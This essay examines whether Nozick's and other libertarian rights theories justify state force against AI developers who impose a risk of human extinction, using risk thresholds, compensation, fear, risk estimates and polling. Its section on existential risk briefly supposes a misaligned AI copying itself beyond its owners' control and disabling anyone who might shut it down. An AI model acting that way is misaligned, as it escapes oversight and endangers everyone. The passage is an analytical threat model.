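# Libertarian arguments for state action against existential risk from AI

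## Libertarian rights, the minimal state and existential risk from AI

Libertarianism is a family of political views in which individual liberty sets tight limits on what anyone, including governments, may force people to do. Its rights-based form holds that force is justified only to protect people's rights. The best-known statement of that form is *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick. Most libertarians distrust laws that restrict artificial intelligence (AI), as they distrust most regulation. But some people who fear that advanced AI might kill everyone argue that libertarian principles permit using force to stop it, and may even require it.

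### Rights as limits on action

Self-ownership is the idea that each person has the kind of control over her own body and labour that an owner has over a thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* uses the example of a nose to distinguish two kinds of right. You have a liberty to scratch your own nose, because you have no duty not to, and a claim against others punching it, because they have an enforceable duty not to interfere. If you agree to a boxing match, you give your opponent permission to punch you, but nobody else. Self-ownership also comes in degrees. The philosopher Bas van der Vossen allows that a duty to rescue others would weaken it without abolishing it, since it would still forbid treating people's bodies, talents and efforts as a common resource.

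A side constraint is a right understood as a limit on what anyone may do, rather than as a goal to promote or trade off. Suppose a thief is about to make off with two bicycles, and you can stop him only by taking a third from a neighbour who has refused to lend it. Taking hers would minimise the number of thefts, but you may not do it if her right is a side constraint. Nozick rejected the aim of minimising rights violations, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights". He held that nobody may kill an innocent person even to stop a murderer from killing three others. Side constraints bind AI regulators as well as developers. A government may not seize an innocent programmer's computers merely because doing so would lower the total risk. It has to show that the programmer is wronging someone or threatening to.

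Nozick argues for rights on the ground that one person's gain can't make up for another person's loss. A dental patient accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and the same person bears the cost and gets the benefit. When a society makes some people bear costs so that others gain more, the people who lose have no other life in which to be compensated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, need not picture society as a giant person. She can say that reducing harm is rational whoever suffers it, and that the dental patient is just the case with one person in it. Nozick therefore needs the further premise that costs and benefits add up only within a life, and then a step from that premise to enforceable rights. The encyclopedia finds his material for that step suggestive but not compelling.

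The non-aggression principle is the rule that no one may initiate force, or the threat of it, against another's person or property. A baker may ruin a rival by selling better bread, but he may not break her window, and if he aims a brick at it, she may use force to stop him. *Nonaggression Axiom*, an article on the website Libertarianism.org, credits the most influential wordings to the novelist Ayn Rand and the economist Murray Rothbard, and adds that most defenders of the principle count threatening to initiate force as aggression too. Including threats matters for extinction risk because people cannot respond with force to an attack that has already killed them.

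However, applying the principle requires knowing what rights people have, as the Stanford Encyclopedia also points out. Whether walking across a field is trespass, for example, depends on who owns the field. Similarly, whether training a dangerous AI is aggression depends on whether people have a right not to be exposed to the danger.

A minimal state, or night-watchman state, only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Nozick argued that the state may not force some citizens to aid others or forbid people, for their own good, to do things. It therefore could not make you pay for a neighbour's schooling or wear a seat belt. Stopping an AI developer from killing other people violates neither limit, so the minimal state is the natural place to look for a libertarian case for state action against existential risk from AI. How such a state would pay for this work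 is less clear. Nozick compares it to a scheme of tax-funded vouchers for protection, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this language ill-chosen because, on its reading, his minimal state imposes no taxes.

### The libertarian camps

People who share this vocabulary disagree about whether there should be a state, and the disagreement carries over to AI. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) traces the disagreement to American libertarian circles of the 1960s. Rand wanted a minimal state, while Rothbard wanted no state and thought that firms should sell protection and arbitration like any other service. In 1969 Roy Childs put the anarchist case to Rand in an open letter. He argued that if a citizen sets up a service that competes with the state's police and courts, the state must either initiate force by shutting it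 down or tolerate it, which would mean giving up its monopoly on force and becoming just one more competitor.

Nozick tried to supply the answer that Rand had not. He imagined protection firms competing until one of them, or an alliance, dominated a territory. The dominant firm forbids outsiders from using unreliable methods of justice against its clients, and compensates them by offering its own protection, sometimes below the market price. Nozick argued that the firm thereby becomes a minimal state without violating anybody's rights. The decisive step is the ban on risky conduct, so a defender of Nozick's minimal state needs a theory of when risk alone justifies force, even before considering AI. Warren thinks this step fails. Rothbard objected that once a person's "risky" activities justify force against him, there is virtually no limit to the use of force.

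An anarchist can still think that people may defend themselves against a laboratory that is about to kill them. But she rejects a single body that claims the sole right to defend them and makes everyone else submit to its judgement of the danger.

Other libertarians defend liberty by its consequences. The economists Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman, whose writings are often credited with converting Nozick to libertarianism, did not favour natural rights, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Nozick. The encyclopedia's general entry on libertarianism mentions rule utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right rules are those that make people best off, as one possible basis. Rothbard, according to a discussion at Econlib, quickly dismissed the utilitarian defence and argued from self-ownership. For libertarians who argue from consequences, the AI question is largely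 an empirical one of whether a restriction would prevent more harm than it caused, given the people who would administer it. They can accept a ban without showing that the developer has wronged anyone, and can oppose one even when he has.

Left- and right-libertarians also disagree over who may claim land and other natural resources, but this matters less here. Both sides recognise similar rights over the person, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and those are the rights at stake when somebody risks killing people.

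### What existential risk from AI means

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. An earthquake that kills a million people is not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors can rebuild. With AI, the worry is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nate Soares, a longtime researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), said in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI set out to build machines that exceed people at all mental tasks, not to make chatbots. They have not yet succeeded, but in late 2026 the best models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.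 In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Disaster could come from a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers train a model by rewarding good performance rather than writing its aims directly, so a system that scores well may have picked up some other aim that happened to go along with the score. If it outclassed people at planning, hacking and engineering, and had access to money, servers and laboratories, it could copy itself out of its owners' reach and then disable anything or anyone that might shut it down. Disaster could also come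 from misuse of an obedient system, if somebody tells it to design a pathogen that spreads quickly and kills nearly everyone. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger lies in the raw power that superintelligence would confer and in the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue machine implausible and don't consider other routes to disaster.

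### The developer who touches no one

A company might train an AI model on its own computers, in its own building, with staff who agreed to be there. It damages nobody's property and enters nobody's land, so by the usual libertarian test it isn't interfering with anyone. But if the more pessimistic forecasts are right, it is endangering every person alive, and nearly all of them never agreed to the risk. The company is at liberty to train the model only if it has no duty to refrain, and whether it has that duty is what is in dispute.

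Misalignment and misuse raise different problems for libertarian theory. If an AI company's own system escapes and kills people, no other person's decision comes between the company's act and the deaths. If a murderer uses an obedient model, the murderer is clearly an aggressor, and the company looks more like a shop that sold him a kitchen knife or, less charitably, dynamite.

Some feared futures would violate no libertarian right. Machines might gradually outbid humans for jobs, land and energy through honest trade, just as a better baker outcompetes a rival. As long as people's property stayed secure, a libertarian who hated this outcome would still have no grounds for using force to stop it. A libertarian case for coercion therefore has to concern killing, taking property, or the threat of either.

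The argument also has to concern coercion specifically. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* quotes a later book in which Nozick described political philosophy as mainly the theory of what behaviour "legitimately may be enforced". People don't need a theory of rights to justify calling an AI company reckless, boycotting it or refusing to work for it. Showing that a state may use force against AI also doesn't show that it *must*. Nozick and the anarchists agree that a right not to be attacked doesn't give anyone a right to be defended, which people have to acquire separately, usually by contract.

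### Two opposed starting points

Soares, writing as So8res (2023), thinks in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* that stopping AI developers requires no exception to libertarianism. Someone can value freedom and still want to stop her neighbour from punching her. In his view, people can likewise value freedom and want to stop a developer that exposes them to a risk of death without paying them enough in advance to offset it. Until the developer pays, he regards the exposure as a form of theft.

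The argument assumes that imposing a large enough risk is itself a wrong, which Rothbard disputed. It also supports state action only indirectly. Soares advocates a worldwide shutdown that states would enforce, but he calls governments a last resort, does not expect them to succeed, and would prefer that people refuse to trade with developers who will not pay. An anarchist could agree with everything he says about the developers and still deny that a government may act on it.

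Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reached the opposite conclusion that March in a Vox essay, *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (Belfield, 2023). He was responding to the investor Peter Thiel, who had told the Oxford Union that university science had stalled because people in universities had come to find it too dangerous. Belfield replied that he rarely meets technologists who are too fearful, and that besides slowing down, people in his field also try to speed up protective work such as vaccine production and AI alignment. He did not think speed would be enough, and wanted safety tests for high-risk AI systems, stricter requirements for biological laboratories, and international agreements like the nuclear arms control treaties. He did not think private refuges were a solution either. Thiel had bought 193 acres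 in New Zealand, but a local in a pub there had already identified the land as the place to go for food and water in an emergency.

The essay's title is stronger than its argument supports. Belfield contends that markets and individual effort cannot prevent extinction on their own, and that Thiel is wrong to think regulation only makes things worse. These are claims about what works, so a follower of Nozick could grant both and still ask whether compulsory safety tests protect anyone's rights. If they do, a minimal state may impose them, and there is a libertarian approach after all. The essay is a more serious problem for libertarians who argue from consequences, as Belfield says Thiel does.

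Thiel told the podcast Conversations with Tyler in 2024 that he was "still mostly a libertarian", and his more recent talks focus on the danger of the state itself. Fortune (2026) reported lectures in which he portrayed the Antichrist of this century as a self-described protector who promises peace, safety and an end to technological risk, and presented the choice as one between a one-world state and an Armageddon-style collapse. Without the theology, this is the familiar libertarian worry that a power strong enough to stop every dangerous laboratory on Earth would also be dangerous, and that nobody could escape it by moving elsewhere.

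A libertarian who proposes to use force against an AI developer therefore has a good many questions to answer:

1. How likely must a harm be before imposing the risk of it violates anyone's rights?
2. May others forbid the dangerous activity outright, or must they allow it as long as someone pays compensation?
3. Could liability, insurance or advance payment make developers bear the cost of a risk of extinction?
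4. May anyone use force before harm has happened, against people who intend none?
5. John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets society use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. Does it cover a catastrophe that is improbable?
6. Do people not yet born have rights that extinction would violate?
7. Do individual rights give way when respecting them would lead to catastrophe?
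8. Is defence against AI a proper task for a minimal state?
9. Would real politicians and officials, with incentives of their own, do the job well enough to justify giving them the power?
10. How do current AI laws and bills measure up to these standards?

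## How likely a harm must be before imposing it violates rights

Nozick calls an act a boundary crossing if it enters the area protected by another person's rights without that person's consent. Punches and burglaries are boundary crossings. Driving to the shops usually isn't, but there is a small chance that the driver will hit a pedestrian, which would be one. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick conceded that such risky acts pose serious problems for a theory of natural rights, and he asked how small a chance of harm can still violate the rights of the person who faces it.

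Only some risks of a boundary crossing can plausibly count as rights violations. If all of them did, nobody could drive, fly a plane or keep a gas stove without the consent of everyone whom an accident might hurt. If none did, a man could hold a revolver with one loaded chamber to a stranger's head and pull the trigger without wronging anyone, as long as the gun didn't fire. Whether AI developers are violating anyone's rights depends on where the line falls between these extremes.

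### The expected-harm rule

Nozick first suggested that the cut-off might be lower for worse harms, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could violate rights even if a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bruise did not. (The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg later gave lawmakers a similar sliding scale.) He then stated the idea as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that an act harms a particular person, and *H* the size of the harm to him. The act violates his rights if

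*p* × *H* ≥ *V*,

where *V* is a fixed value, the same for all acts.

But natural-rights theorists think stealing a penny violates the owner's rights. The thief is certain to cause the loss, so *p* is 1, and *V* can be no greater than the harm of losing a penny. If death counts as a harm of $10 million, an act that gives someone at least a one-in-a-billion chance of dying also violates his rights, because his expected loss is at least a penny. The same theorists forbid stealing even a pin, so *V* must be lower still. As *V* falls towards zero, the rule approaches the ban on all risk that Nozick wanted to avoid.

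A defender of the rule could set *V* higher and say that petty theft is wrong because the thief knowingly takes what belongs to someone else. But then expected harm isn't what makes theft a rights violation, and it is unclear why expected harm should determine whether imposing a risk is one.

Nozick suspected that the question was badly framed. He wrote in a footnote that if you start with probabilities that vary continuously, any threshold other than 0 or 1 will look arbitrary. A better theory might start from some other feature of risky acts, and could then forbid one act while allowing another with a higher expected harm. He added that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of this kind.

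### One person at a time

The rule applies to the expected harm to each person, without adding up harms across people. Suppose an AI project will kill either everyone or no one, so that all 8.3 billion people alive face the same chance of dying. The table shows three such projects, again counting a death as a loss of $10 million.

| Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths | Expected loss to each person |
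|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,300 | $10 |
| 0.38% | About 31.5 million | $38,000 |
| 1% | 83 million | $100,000 |

Each person's complaint about being put at risk does not depend on how many others are at risk. A project that gave each of 8.3 billion people a 1% chance of death would cause 83 million expected deaths. If it gave only one hermit that 1% chance, it would cause a hundredth of an expected death, but the hermit would have exactly the same complaint as each of the 8.3 billion.

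A utilitarian would say that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is about as bad as 8,300 certain deaths, or worse if she also counts the lost future. Nozick can't reason this way, because he denies that there is any social entity that suffers the total. If *V* were an expected loss of $100, his rule would allow the first project in the table, which many people will count against it. But counting person by person also makes the case against AI simpler, because a critic needs to show only that the developer gives some individual too high a chance of being killed, not that extinction is uniquely terrible.

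About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and roughly 240 million people hold driving licences. Even if drivers are responsible for every death, the average driver has about a one in two trillion chance of killing any particular one of the country's 340 million residents in a year. A 1% chance of death from AI is about 20 billion times larger. So accepting driving because it adds so little to each stranger's danger doesn't commit anyone to accepting AI.

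### Many small risks

Together, however, American drivers give each resident about a 1 in 8,500 chance of dying on the roads in a year. Nozick saw that acts too safe to frighten anyone individually can together frighten everybody, and that removing one of them would leave people just as afraid. He thought there was a case for prohibiting the collection as a whole, but that banning every act in it would be needlessly strict, since some could go ahead without bad effects.

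Suppose rights forbid anyone to impose a 1% chance of death, and five AI companies each impose an independent chance of 0.5%. Each company stays below the limit, but together they expose each person to about a 2.5% chance of death. A single company that trained ten models in a row at 0.5% each would impose a total of almost 5%. If the limit applies to each act separately, a developer can comply by dividing its work into smaller acts.

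Someone then has to decide which acts to allow. Nozick noted that people might allow mining and railways because they are valuable, even though they endanger a passer-by as much as compulsory Russian roulette with enough empty chambers. But in a state of nature, where there is no government, nobody is entitled to make that decision for everyone. With AI, the people responsible are at least easier to identify, because few companies can train the most capable models. But each company can argue that stopping would hardly reduce the danger, because its rivals would carry on. That argument is hard to answer if the limit applies to each company separately.

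In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz (1978) traced the difficulty to two of Nozick's assumptions. Nozick assumed that any principle about risk must be one that a person acting alone could enforce. He also treated each risky act as an isolated event in which one person endangers another, although people bear risks from many others at once and create risks of their own. Rabinowitz preferred public rules that assign permissions to take risks, judged by how closely they achieve a chosen result. He thought democratic procedures might settle who makes and enforces the rules.

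For AI, such a rule might cap the total risk of death that developers may impose and give each developer a share. A minimal state could adopt it. Rabinowitz acknowledged that his argument didn't by itself refute Nozick's view that only a minimal state is just, though such a state would have to choose its rule-makers democratically. The problem for a libertarian is that a majority could vote for a cap that is far too high, which would expose people to a danger they had never agreed to.

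### Risks that people exchange

Charles Fried, a professor of law at Harvard, suggested a way to permit ordinary risks without asking everyone's consent. He thought people would be willing to let one another impose "normal" risks of death because each would gain the freedom to do the same. For example, I let you drive past my house in return for being allowed to drive past yours. Neither of us is especially disadvantaged, and the risks you impose on me are ones I would take for my own purposes.

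Nozick thought that paying each person for each risk would be fairer but enormously cumbersome to arrange. He also saw that Fried's pool is unfair to some people. A child who dies in a road accident never benefits from imposing risks on others, and the fact that other children will grow up to drive doesn't help her.

Some uses of AI fit the pool quite well. A driverless car endangers pedestrians roughly as other cars do, and most adults can use one or drive themselves. The development of superintelligence doesn't fit, because a few companies impose the risk on everyone, while a farmer in Malawi can do nothing comparable to them in return. The risk also isn't a normal one if it is anywhere near 1%. And every child alive would bear it, so the unfairness to children that Nozick treated as marginal would be central to the scheme.

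A developer might reply that everyone gets something in exchange for the risk, such as cheaper goods or cures for diseases, and that AI might even save enough lives to lower a person's total chance of an early death. But Nozick's rights protect people's choices rather than their interests. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* explains this distinction with the example of pushing someone out of the path of a car. The push is good for him, so it could not wrong him if rights protected only interests, but if they protect choices, what matters is whether he consents. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient merely because the operation would probably lengthen his life. On this view, a developer likewise may not gamble with unwilling people's lives merely because the odds favor them. Using a chatbot doesn't amount to consent, because using a company's product doesn't mean accepting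 the risks of its other research.

### Pollution, photons and aeroplanes

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke held that people have natural rights to their own persons and to what they acquire by their labour. In *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985), the philosopher Peter Railton argues that theories in this tradition may be both too strict and too lax. If any unwanted smoke that drifts onto my land violates my rights, most industry has to close. But if a wrong requires actual damage, my neighbour may put me in grave danger as long as no damage results. An AI company would then wrong its neighbours with the exhaust from its generators, but not by exposing them to a 1% chance of death. Railton thinks this laxity should especially trouble people who defend Lockean rights as a way of respecting persons, and that amendments to the theory generally raise more problems than they solve.

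A natural-rights theorist can answer by locating the wrong in the conduct rather than the damage. *Are There Any Environmental Rights?* (Lercher 2007) defends a right against negligent, reckless or intentional risk imposition, and a liberty to act in ways that are none of these. This looks like the kind of theory that Nozick's footnote called for. On this view, a drunk driver on a short, empty road violates people's rights and a sober driver on a long journey over ice does not, even though the sober driver may be more likely to kill someone.

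On this approach, a developer who trains a model he believes has a 10% chance of killing everyone is reckless by any ordinary standard. A developer who has investigated thoroughly and has good reason to think the danger negligible is not reckless, even if he turns out to be wrong. But lawyers usually call a risk reckless only if it is also unjustified. To decide that, they have to weigh the danger against the value of the activity, which is the kind of weighing natural-rights theorists hoped to avoid.

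The anarchist economist David Friedman raised a related problem about much smaller harms. If I have an absolute right to control my land, he argued, then the light from your lamp trespasses on it just as a laser beam would, and you need my permission to breathe out carbon dioxide nearby. Risk raises the same problem. Most people agree that you may knock a revolver out of my hand if I am playing Russian roulette with your head. Friedman asked whether you still may if the revolver has a thousand chambers, or a million. He also asked whether the pilot of a private plane, who has a tiny chance of going far off course and crashing, must first get permission from everyone within a thousand miles.

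Friedman knew that no libertarian believes this. He argued that once libertarians say only significant violations count, someone has to decide which ones are significant. If the owner doesn't decide, people are judging rules by their consequences after all. Saying that we all silently consent to one another's small risks doesn't help, because a defender of taxes can say the same about taxes.

Block (2011), in *David Friedman and Libertarianism*, replied on behalf of Rothbard's followers that the law has always ignored trifles. He also cited Rothbard's view that a court should stop a radio transmission only if someone proves beyond reasonable doubt that it harms a person. J. C. Lester, in *A Critical Commentary on Block 2011*, thinks the appeal to trifles gives sensible results but doesn't solve the philosophical problem, since photons and radio waves do enter other people's property. He also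 thinks Rothbard's standard can't be right, because a transmission might cause detectable but insignificant harm and bring huge benefits.

Lester would instead compare what each side imposes on the other and prefer the lesser imposition. A ban on flying would burden pilots and passengers far more than the remote chance of a falling plane burdens people on the ground, so flying is permissible. In compulsory Russian roulette, nearly all of the imposition falls on the person forced to play. By this standard, a serious chance of death for everyone clearly outweighs a developer's wish to train a particular model. But if the comparison adds up impositions across many people, it comes close to the "utilitarianism of rights" that Nozick rejected.

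I think a natural-rights theorist does better with a distinction that *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* draws between infringing a right and violating it.

A boundary crossing infringes a right, but violates it only if there is no conclusive justification. Lightly striking someone might infringe his right over his body without violating it, if the blow were the only way to save millions of lives. Similarly, every flight might infringe the rights of the people below without violating them. Nozick could not easily accept this, because he held that rights are absolute or very nearly so. The distinction also does not answer Friedman's question of where to draw the line. But AI is a hard case for libertarians only if its risk is close to the line, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of death is clearly not trivial.

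### Estimates of the risk

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey to date of AI researchers on this subject, with 2,778 participants who had published at leading AI venues. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment of humanity. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the survey included four versions of this question. The median answer was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other.

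Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined because he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. The wording also poses a problem for libertarians. Humanity could lose its power through honest trade, which would violate nobody's rights, so part of the 5% may not count toward the risk of a rights violation.

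Superforecasters, people with strong records in prediction contests, have given lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent figures from a survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and at 1% and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Extinction would be worse than this catastrophe,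 so the same experts' estimates for extinction should be no higher.

The median expert in the survey also gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. At that probability, if the event killed exactly 50 people at random, each person alive would have about one chance in 270 million of dying in it. Because Nozick's rule considers the risk to each person separately, it gives each of us a much weaker complaint about this likely disaster than about an unlikely extinction.

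Some people who build AI are far more worried. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but said there was a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

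These forecasts are mostly about future systems. If today's models pose little danger, a rights theory could permit them and still forbid more capable models that developers were no better at controlling.

### When estimates differ by a factor of a hundred

Well-informed people can thus put the risk at 0.1% or at 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. She is right that they aren't measured frequencies, since nobody has built a superintelligence. But a lack of data doesn't make the risk zero, and a rule that depends on the probability of harm still needs an estimate of it.

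Using the developer's own estimate would reward wishful thinking, because the people most willing to build a dangerous system are often those who think it safe. Using the estimate of whoever is most afraid would let anyone with a frightening theory veto his neighbour's phone mast. An impartial judge might instead give weight to both camps. Suppose she is 90% confident in the estimate of 0.1% and gives the estimate of 10% the remaining tenth of her confidence. Her own estimate is then

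0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%.

Most of her estimate of the risk comes from the pessimists' view, even though she thinks they are probably wrong. To bring that estimate down to one in a million, she would have to be at least 99.999% sure that they were wrong. The same arithmetic would give great influence to anyone who invented a large enough danger, so she should give weight only to estimates whose reasons other people can examine and criticise.

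If the state mistakenly stops a developer whose work is safe, it also wrongs someone, because it uses force against a person who has violated nobody's rights. But libertarians who accept courts already accept some risk of using force against innocent people. As Friedman pointed out, a court that convicts a man when it is 98% sure of his guilt runs a 2% risk of punishing an innocent person.

The court would have to establish that the developer is imposing a serious risk, not that people will die. Similarly, nobody can prove that the next pull of the trigger in Russian roulette will fire a bullet, but it is enough to prove that the gun is loaded. People disagree about how likely AI is to kill people, which is like disagreeing about how many chambers the gun has. But a man who points a loaded revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger violates the stranger's rights whether it has ten chambers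 or a thousand. For a rights theory, whether the risk is 0.1% or 10% therefore matters less than whether there is any risk at all.

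## Forbidding a dangerous activity or allowing it with compensation

People often settle accidental harms with money. A driver who dents a parked car pays for the repair, and nobody thinks he should have stayed off the road. An AI developer might ask for the same treatment and offer to pay if anything goes wrong.

Nozick listed three ways to treat an act that might cross somebody's boundary:

1. Others may forbid the act and punish anyone who does it, even if he harms nobody or pays for the harm.
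2. Anyone may do the act, provided that he compensates the people whose boundaries he actually crosses.
3. Anyone may do the act, provided that he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk, whether or not he harms them.

Suppose a firm wants to store fireworks beside a village of 100 houses, each worth $300,000. The fireworks would give each house a one in a thousand chance of burning down in any year. Under the first option, the villagers may keep the fireworks out. Under the second, the firm pays $300,000 whenever a house burns down. Under the third, it pays every household at least $300 a year for living with the danger. Nozick noticed that people can turn the third option into the second by pooling their payments. The village would collect at least $30,000 a year, enough to replace the one house that burns down every ten years on average.

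### Paying the victims of an extinction

The second option is much cheaper to run than the third, because most risky acts harm no one and so require no payment. Deaths are harder to compensate, since the victim can't spend the money. Nozick suggested that the law could require payment to the victim's estate and let people sell the right to that payment while they were alive. If a chemical plant exposed a man to a 1% chance of death and the law set the payment at $10 million, a company that bought many such claims might pay him nearly $100,000 for his, whether or not the plant later killed him.

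Selling claims to compensation doesn't work for extinction, because the buyer could collect only if everyone had died, including its own staff, the developer and the judges. The claim is worthless whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%. A developer could promise $10 million or $10 trillion for each death at no cost.

The promise also wouldn't deter anyone. Nozick worked out when a duty to pay fails to deter a wrongdoer who might escape. Let *p* be the chance of catching him and *G* his gain if he gets away. If he is caught, he pays compensation *C* and the cost *E* of finding and trying him, and he suffers the distress *D* of arrest and trial. Deterrence looks unlikely if

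*p* × (*C* + *D* + *E*) < (1 − *p*) × *G*.

Suppose a burglar has a 20% chance of arrest, gains $1,000 if he gets away and bears total costs of $2,500 if the police catch him. His expected gain is $800 and his expected loss is $500. After an extinction, nobody is left to make an arrest, so the chance of arrest, *p*, is zero and the size of the payment makes no difference. The developer would lose his own life too, but that deters him only if he believes in the danger.

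Nozick pointed out that if nobody can compensate for an injury, a rule that allows it on condition of payment in effect forbids it. Nobody can compensate for extinction, so allowing a dangerous activity with compensation forbids causing extinction if actual payment is required, but lets a developer risk everyone's lives without paying anything if a promise is enough.

Smaller disasters are different. If an AI system killed 50 people, there would still be courts, heirs and probably a company with money.

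### The price of permission

The third option avoids this problem because people receive compensation while they are alive. But Nozick had more general objections to letting people cross a boundary as long as they pay for it.

One problem with allowing a dangerous activity as long as victims are fully compensated is that the party imposing the risk keeps the whole gain from the exchange. Suppose a developer would pay up to $500 for permission to expose Ana to a small risk, and she would accept no less than $100. Nozick defines full compensation as the amount that leaves a person no worse off than she would otherwise have been, which for Ana is $100. If the developer may go ahead without asking her and then pay $100, it keeps the entire $400 gain. If it had to ask first, she might hold out for $300. Nozick called the amount that bargaining would have produced "market compensation". He had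 no theory of a fair price, but he saw no reason why one side should always get the whole gain, and he thought the best way to find the market figure was to let people bargain.

The rule would also undermine ownership. Anyone could take your bicycle by leaving its value in cash, and would own it until somebody else took it the same way.

Paying everyone in advance isn't enough to make a risk fair if the developer or a court sets the price, because people also need to be able to refuse. If they can refuse, their consent makes the risk permissible, and the payment is just what they accept in return. This applies to schemes that would make AI companies pay the public in advance for the risk of extinction.

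### Fear

Nozick's best-known objection is about fear. He imagines a man who hears that someone slipped outside a house, broke his arm and collected $2,000, and who thinks that person was lucky. A stranger then tells the man, "I may break your arm in the next month," and promises to pay him $2,000 if it happens. Nozick expects the man to spend the month jumping at noises, even if he thinks $2,000 would fully make up for a broken arm.

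The stranger could pay his victim for the month of fear as well as for the arm. But if the law allowed assaults followed by payment, people whom nobody ever attacked would be afraid too. No particular attacker would have caused their fear, so nobody would compensate them for it. Nozick concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding such acts outright. By contrast, he argued, you wouldn't be afraid if you knew that someone might take your car next month and would pay you in full for the inconvenience.

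Nozick considered a very rich attacker who announced his plans and paid everyone the announcement frightened. He replied that people would still worry about announcements they had missed, though he admitted that this fear might be too faint to justify a ban. In a footnote, he wondered whether someone who imposes a risk might hand out tranquillisers instead of money.

On this view, fear alone never justifies a ban, because only an act that crosses a boundary can be forbidden. People who dread losing their jobs to AI therefore may not stop a company from selling it. A ban can also be justified without fear. Nozick would let others stop a man who judges guilt by reading tea leaves, even if he does it only once in ten years, too rarely to frighten the public.

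Many Americans do say they are worried about extinction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of US adults released on September 30, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. But "concerned" is ambiguous, because someone might be very concerned about extinction because it would be terrible, while thinking it extremely unlikely.

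*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll that asked about likelihood instead. Of 3,008 registered voters interviewed between May 29 and June 3, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, yet only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Some of those who thought extinction likely but didn't name AI may feel that they can do nothing about it. But they don't seem as afraid as the man waiting for a stranger to break his arm.

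Other polls measure a vaguer unease. In late June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. A follower of Nozick should give this result little weight, because daily life includes chatbots and AI-written advertisements, which mostly cross nobody's boundary.

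Fear of AI also varies with politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives it barely moved, from 45% to 44%, though both groups face the same danger. If bans rested on fear, a company's freedom to train a model would depend partly on what people had been reading. Nozick saw a similar weakness in his argument. He wondered whether people who grew up amid random violence might learn to tolerate it, in which case fear would not be a very deep explanation of why we forbid assault.

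None of these polls asked whether people would still be afraid if, like the man with the threatened arm, they knew they would be compensated in full. There is little point in asking this about extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the money. The case for forbidding a serious risk of extinction is therefore stronger if it relies on the impossibility of compensation rather than on fear.

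### When nobody can ask everyone

Nozick didn't want to forbid every boundary crossing without prior consent either. If the law punished all of them, including accidents, even people with the best intentions would live in fear of punishment. Getting consent can also be impossible or extremely expensive, for example when nobody knows who the victim will be, or when he is spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. Nozick thought people may do some of these acts if the benefits are great enough and they compensate the victim afterwards. He never found an exact rule, but he excluded acts that cause general fear, and he set aside cases where the only obstacle is the victim's refusal.

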